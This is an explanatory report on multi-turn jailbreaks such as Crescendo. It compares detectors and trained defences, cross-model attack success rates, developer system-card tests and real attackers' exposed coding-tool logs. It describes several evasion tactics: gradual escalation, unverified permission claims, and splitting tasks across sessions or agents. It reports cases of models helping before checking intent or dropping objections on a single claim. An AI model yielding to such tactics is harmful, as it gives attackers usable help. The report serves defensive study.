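In the Crescendo paper, Russinovich and colleagues suggested using Crescendomation to generate conversations for safety training. Miah and colleagues took a similar approach with TRACE, a defence they published in August 2026. They collected 4,000 attack conversations from five automated methods, including Crescendo, and added harmless conversations, some of them on sensitive subjects. They used both sets to train Llama-3.1-8B to assess the conversation before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim to authority, and then scores both an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's intent. From these it decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse.

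The researchers tested TRACE and several other defences on 120 forbidden tasks that they had kept out of training. They also measured how often each defence allowed a full answer to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Crescendo's success rate | Full compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| Neural barrier filter | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.1% | 90.3% |
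| Self-Reminder | 25.8% | 61.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 93.3% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 53.1% |

STAIR, which trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts, stopped Crescendo in five more of the 120 tasks than TRACE did, but it fully answered barely half of the harmless requests. TRACE kept the attack's success rate low without making the model more reluctant to help.

TRACE was trained on Crescendo conversations, so the 14.2% success rate measures its defence against a familiar kind of attack. Two attack methods missing from its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, down from 80.8% and 48.3% on the unprotected model, which is good evidence that the training generalises. The compliance figures are less reassuring for long conversations because they come from single-prompt tests.

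### Detectors that work from outside the model

A company can also leave the chatbot unchanged and have a separate detector read the conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the security company Zscaler. The detector condenses each turn into a short numerical summary, looks for patterns across the summaries, and returns to the details of a turn when necessary. On 14,038 conversations, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the alternatives tested, scored 0.07 lower and raised false alarms at twice the rate.

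SpecGuard uses explicit rules instead of a trained classifier. Its text-matching patterns turn each exchange into simple facts, such as whether the user asked the model to continue or whether the reply contained a procedure. Ten rules define forbidden combinations of these facts, and six of the rules span two consecutive turns. Every rule requires that the model gave substantial help, so a suspicious question followed by a refusal does not raise an alarm. Each alarm identifies the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a human reviewer can check the decision.

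Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations in Chinese and English. It caught between 90.7% and 98.4% of the violations and attacks, depending on the collection, and raised false alarms on 2.8% to 10.7% of the other conversations. On one English collection, the rules that span two turns caught 184 attacks that the single-turn rules had missed, while adding five false alarms.

These results may not apply to Crescendo, for which the paper's main results give no separate figure. The two rules the paper gives in full apply only when the user states or pursues a harmful objective, while a Crescendo user avoids naming the goal. Other rules may cover that case, but only a direct test could show how well they do so.

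Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran such a test on another kind of detector, with poor results. Their detector, based on an earlier method called GradSafe, measures how a message would push the model's internal settings if the model complied, and compares this with the typical effect of a harmful request. It reads only the user's messages, so it can act before the model replies. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary conversation, so 50% is no better than guessing. The score was 81% for attacks written by people. For 149 successful Crescendo attacks, it was 50% when the detector read one message at a time and about 31% when it read three together, which means that with the longer context it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats.

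Longer context therefore does not help every detector, though Microsoft's 2024 post might suggest that it does. Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline to harmless messages diluting the faint signal from the few that matter. On a second model, though, longer context gave slightly better results on the human-written attacks. The detector also never received the chatbot's replies, where the harmful text in a Crescendo attack accumulates, so it was missing most of the evidence.

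### False alarms, delay and separate sessions

The same study shows that a laboratory estimate of false alarms can be far too low. Sheta and Masoudi set their detector's threshold using tidy, computer-generated conversations, and it wrongly flagged 8.7% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Real users write ambiguous requests, role-play and discuss sensitive subjects. A few of the flagged conversations did contain jailbreak attempts, but far too few to explain the difference.

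Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. At SpecGuard's best false-alarm rate of 2.8%, a million conversations would produce about 28,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Blocking every flagged conversation would mostly block legitimate users. This is a good reason to do as Anthropic does and use a low-compute detector to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

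*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of the same name that combines a risk score for the newest message with assessments of the earlier conversation and the model's replies. Once THRD refuses a request, it refuses everything else in that conversation. This stops an attacker from rephrasing and trying again, and in one test removing the rule raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. But a student whose chemistry question triggers a false alarm would have to start a new chat. The researchers measured wrongful refusals with single prompts, so their figures don't count the harmless follow-up questions THRD would refuse after a false alarm. They did not test THRD on Crescendo, but it held two other multi-turn attacks to success rates between 0.2% and 4.0%.

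The defences vary widely in how much computation they need. THRD added about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, too slow for most chat services. SpecGuard needed about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary computer processor. TRACE wrote an average of 251 tokens, or word fragments, of hidden reasoning per turn in harmless conversations, which delays the reply and uses more computation. A filter that rereads the entire conversation after each message has more to process as the chat goes on. Unless it can reuse earlier work, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns' worth of text over ten turns, compared with ten for a filter that reads each turn once.

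All these detectors examine one conversation at a time, so none can connect requests that a user spreads over separate sessions. An attacker gains little by splitting Crescendo up this way, because it depends on the text that accumulates within a conversation. The gap matters more when a user can divide a task into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. To catch that, a company would have to link a person's conversations over time, which would intrude more on privacy, and a user with several accounts could still avoid detection.

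## How models of 2025 and 2026 withstand gradual escalation

Newer models still give way to gradual escalation, but how often varies greatly between models. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. All were closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in all), in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies.

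Crescendo succeeded in 20.04% of attempts, the lowest rate of the five multi-turn strategies compared. Role-play, which asks the model to adopt a persona, had the highest rate, 29.89%. Success rates varied much more between models than between strategies. For every strategy, the rates against the most and least vulnerable of the 15 models differed by at least 79.51 percentage points. Crescendo must therefore have succeeded at least 79.5% of the time against one model and at most 20.5% of the time against another, so its 20% average is a poor guide to how well any particular model resists it.

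### What a single-turn score predicts

Most published safety tests use single-turn prompts. Conley and Chang wanted to know whether a model that resists single-turn attacks also resists multi-turn ones. The table gives the average attack success rates for nine of the 15 models, ordered by single-turn score.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
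| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same single-turn score, yet one had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and the other had the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

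A very low single-turn score was still somewhat predictive of how a model would do in conversation. All five Claude models scored below 4% on single prompts and at most 16.20% in conversation. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the only other models in the table below 5% on single prompts, stayed under 25% in conversation. Single-turn scores were a poor guide mainly in the middle and upper range, where a model could be among the best or the worst in conversation.

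One explanation for the odd Nova results is that many of the single-turn prompts used ready-made jailbreak templates. The most effective template, a form of impersonation, succeeded 37.50% of the time across all the models. A model can be vulnerable to such a template and still detect gradual escalation. Conley and Chang did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that the single-turn prompts and multi-turn attacks were separate test sets, so the difference between a model's two scores reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the number of turns. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore more reliable than comparing one model's two scores.

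Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner comparison. With reasoning on, the model works through a request in writing before it answers. This cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, while the single-turn rate fell by only about ten points. Reasoning may let a model consider the whole conversation before it replies, as the TRACE defence trains models to do. However, Cisco made this comparison for only one model, and Grok with reasoning on was still the third most vulnerable model in the study.

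### Weaknesses in Cisco's figures

The researchers tested the models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use, without the instructions and content filters of a finished product. They also chose prompts partly for their ability to jailbreak models. Their rates therefore show how the bare models handled demanding attacks, but are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats go wrong.

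A successful attack can also be fairly trivial. Attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time, but those about forest exploitation succeeded 50.67% of the time and those about branded content 48.00%. It is hard to judge danger from an average that counts these subjects equally. Each rate is based on 75 attacks, about five per model, which is too few to rank models by subject.

Conley and Chang took the verdicts on whether attacks succeeded from Cisco's existing test data. They did not recheck them or report how many came from people and how many from software. They count 1,456 conversations, with about 4.8 attacks in each, but leave unclear how the attacks within a conversation are related. If all the attacks were independent, a measured success rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or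 fail together, the margin is wider. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 all scored between 11% and 13%, which is too close to rank them. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and any of these models is far too large for the margin of error to explain.

Cisco sells AI security, and high failure rates help to sell it, so there is reason for caution about the general level of its figures. It is harder to see why this commercial interest would favour Amazon's models over Google's.

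### Eight models that anyone can download

Cisco had already run a similar test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used Cisco's own testing product, with one language model as attacker and another as judge. They warn that the judge may have made mistakes in both directions, and state that the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

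| Model | Single-turn | All multi-turn | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 92.69% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 89.33% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 80.19% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 49.21% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 50.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 38.31% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 23.90% |

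Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks on every model. The researchers put the increase at two to ten times, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Google's Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

The study attributes Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. That explanation fits poorly with its single-turn rate, which was more than twice that of Phi-4 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with one billion parameters against 70 billion for Llama 3.3. The study cannot determine whether its low multi-turn rate reflects safety or less ability to produce what the attacker wanted.

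The two Cisco studies also differ on which strategy is strongest. In a simple average over the eight open-weight models, role-play came last of the five strategies at about 62%, just below Crescendo at about 64%. Six months later, role-play came first on the closed models. The strategy evidently matters less than the model, and the ranking of strategies may change with the next group of models.

### Why 56% in 2024 and 20% in 2026 are not a trend

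Microsoft's tool succeeded in 56.2% of its runs against GPT-4 in 2024, and Cisco reported a 20% success rate for Crescendo. These figures cannot support the conclusion that models have become nearly three times as resistant.

Microsoft's result is for one model, while Cisco's is an average over 15 and depends heavily on which models are included. If each model had an equal share of the attacks, leaving out the model most vulnerable to Crescendo would lower the average from 20% to 16% or less. Cisco also used its own collection of tasks instead of AdvBench.

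The attacks also differed. Cisco used its own attacker and success labels, and in its 2025 study it grouped Crescendo with "incremental escalation" in general. Measuring a trend would require running the same attack on both old and new models, with the same tasks and the same judge.

### What the developers test

The closest thing to such a series comes from developers who repeat a test on successive models and publish the results in system cards, which report a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a multi-turn test that resembles Crescendo. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

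Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user and tries to steer the tested model gradually towards a harmful outcome. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so scores on different subjects cannot be compared.

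In conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time through the API without extra instructions, and 100% of the time on Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rates were 60% and 94%. The only protection Anthropic added for the claude.ai test was the site's standing instructions to the model, so a product can differ considerably from the bare model that Cisco tested. Businesses that build on the API have to write such instructions themselves, and Anthropic urges them to.

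Anthropic's reviewers also judged the quality of the model's support, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts, so some of the 40% of conversations that failed probably involved poor support rather than successful attacks. The 60% score has a margin of error of 14 points either way, which suggests a test of only about 50 conversations if Anthropic used the usual 95% confidence level. Mythos 5, the previous model, scored 54%, and the difference could easily be chance.

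A newer test covers influence operations, such as campaigns run through networks of invented citizens. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the simulated user gradually reveals the deception. A model fails if it gives even partial help. This standard is stricter than counting only complete forbidden texts as failures, and it suits gradual escalation because an attacker can use partial results.

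Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and noticed lapses directly relevant to Crescendo. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 when a user presented a harmful request as academic or historical work. The experts did not find these lapses widespread, and the model still usually refused to provide the most dangerous practical steps.

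Anthropic's recent reports do not suggest steady progress on long conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic announced the successors to the 5.1 models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

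Anthropic ran the conversation tests for Fable 5.1 without the content filters and monitoring that it uses in production. It tested those protections separately, on cybersecurity questions. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan asked the protected model 200 questions in chat, half of them harmful and half with both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker obtained useful information on two questions, both in the second group. That is a far better result than any model without added protections achieved in Cisco's study, but it covers only one subject, where Anthropic has deliberately set its filters to block too much.

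OpenAI claims clearer progress. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* and the model's system card both describe Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning long sequences of messages and actions. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse, and for GPT-5.6 it used automated attacks to find jailbreaks that work on many requests. The comparison with Sol does not show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini, and it does not separate gradual escalation from other attacks.

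### What criminals do

All these tests use simulated attackers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, studied real ones in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (4 August 2026). It analyzed records of prompts typed into AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Hackers had accidentally exposed the records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

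Most of these attackers used simpler methods than Crescendo. Many told the model that they owned the targeted equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or an authorised search for flaws. The model often accepted this without further checks. One model objected that a bulk-mail scheme was close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the user made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from. Other attackers divided a job among several sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a toolkit that assigned the work to more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

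These methods need different defences. A claim of permission appears in a single message, but neither the model nor a filter can tell from the text whether it is true. Someone has to check who the user is, as Anthropic does before giving people access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. A filter that reads the whole conversation can help against Crescendo, but it cannot detect a task split across sessions.

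Outside testers tried this kind of splitting on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards running. In ten sessions, they asked for general or defensive pieces of work without revealing the target or purpose. Six sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Still, the test shows that one model's refusal offers little protection when the attacker can take the pieces to another model.

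Cisco Talos does not include gradual escalation in its list of evasion methods, but one case comes close. A user with little programming skill asked for a tool to test the defences of a home network by flooding it with traffic. The real purpose emerged only as the work went on, by which time the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly and firmly, but only after it had delivered the basic tool. Anthropic's experts saw the same weakness in simulated conversations, where the model sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent.

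The logs cannot show how common Crescendo is among criminals. They come from people careless enough to leave their records exposed, and from coding tools, where claiming to own a computer helps more than it would in a request for a poison recipe or a manifesto. A skilled Crescendo conversation would also be hard to recognise from the user's messages alone. But the attackers Talos observed had little reason to learn the technique. After a refusal, one of them switched to a model without safety restrictions, which completed the task.
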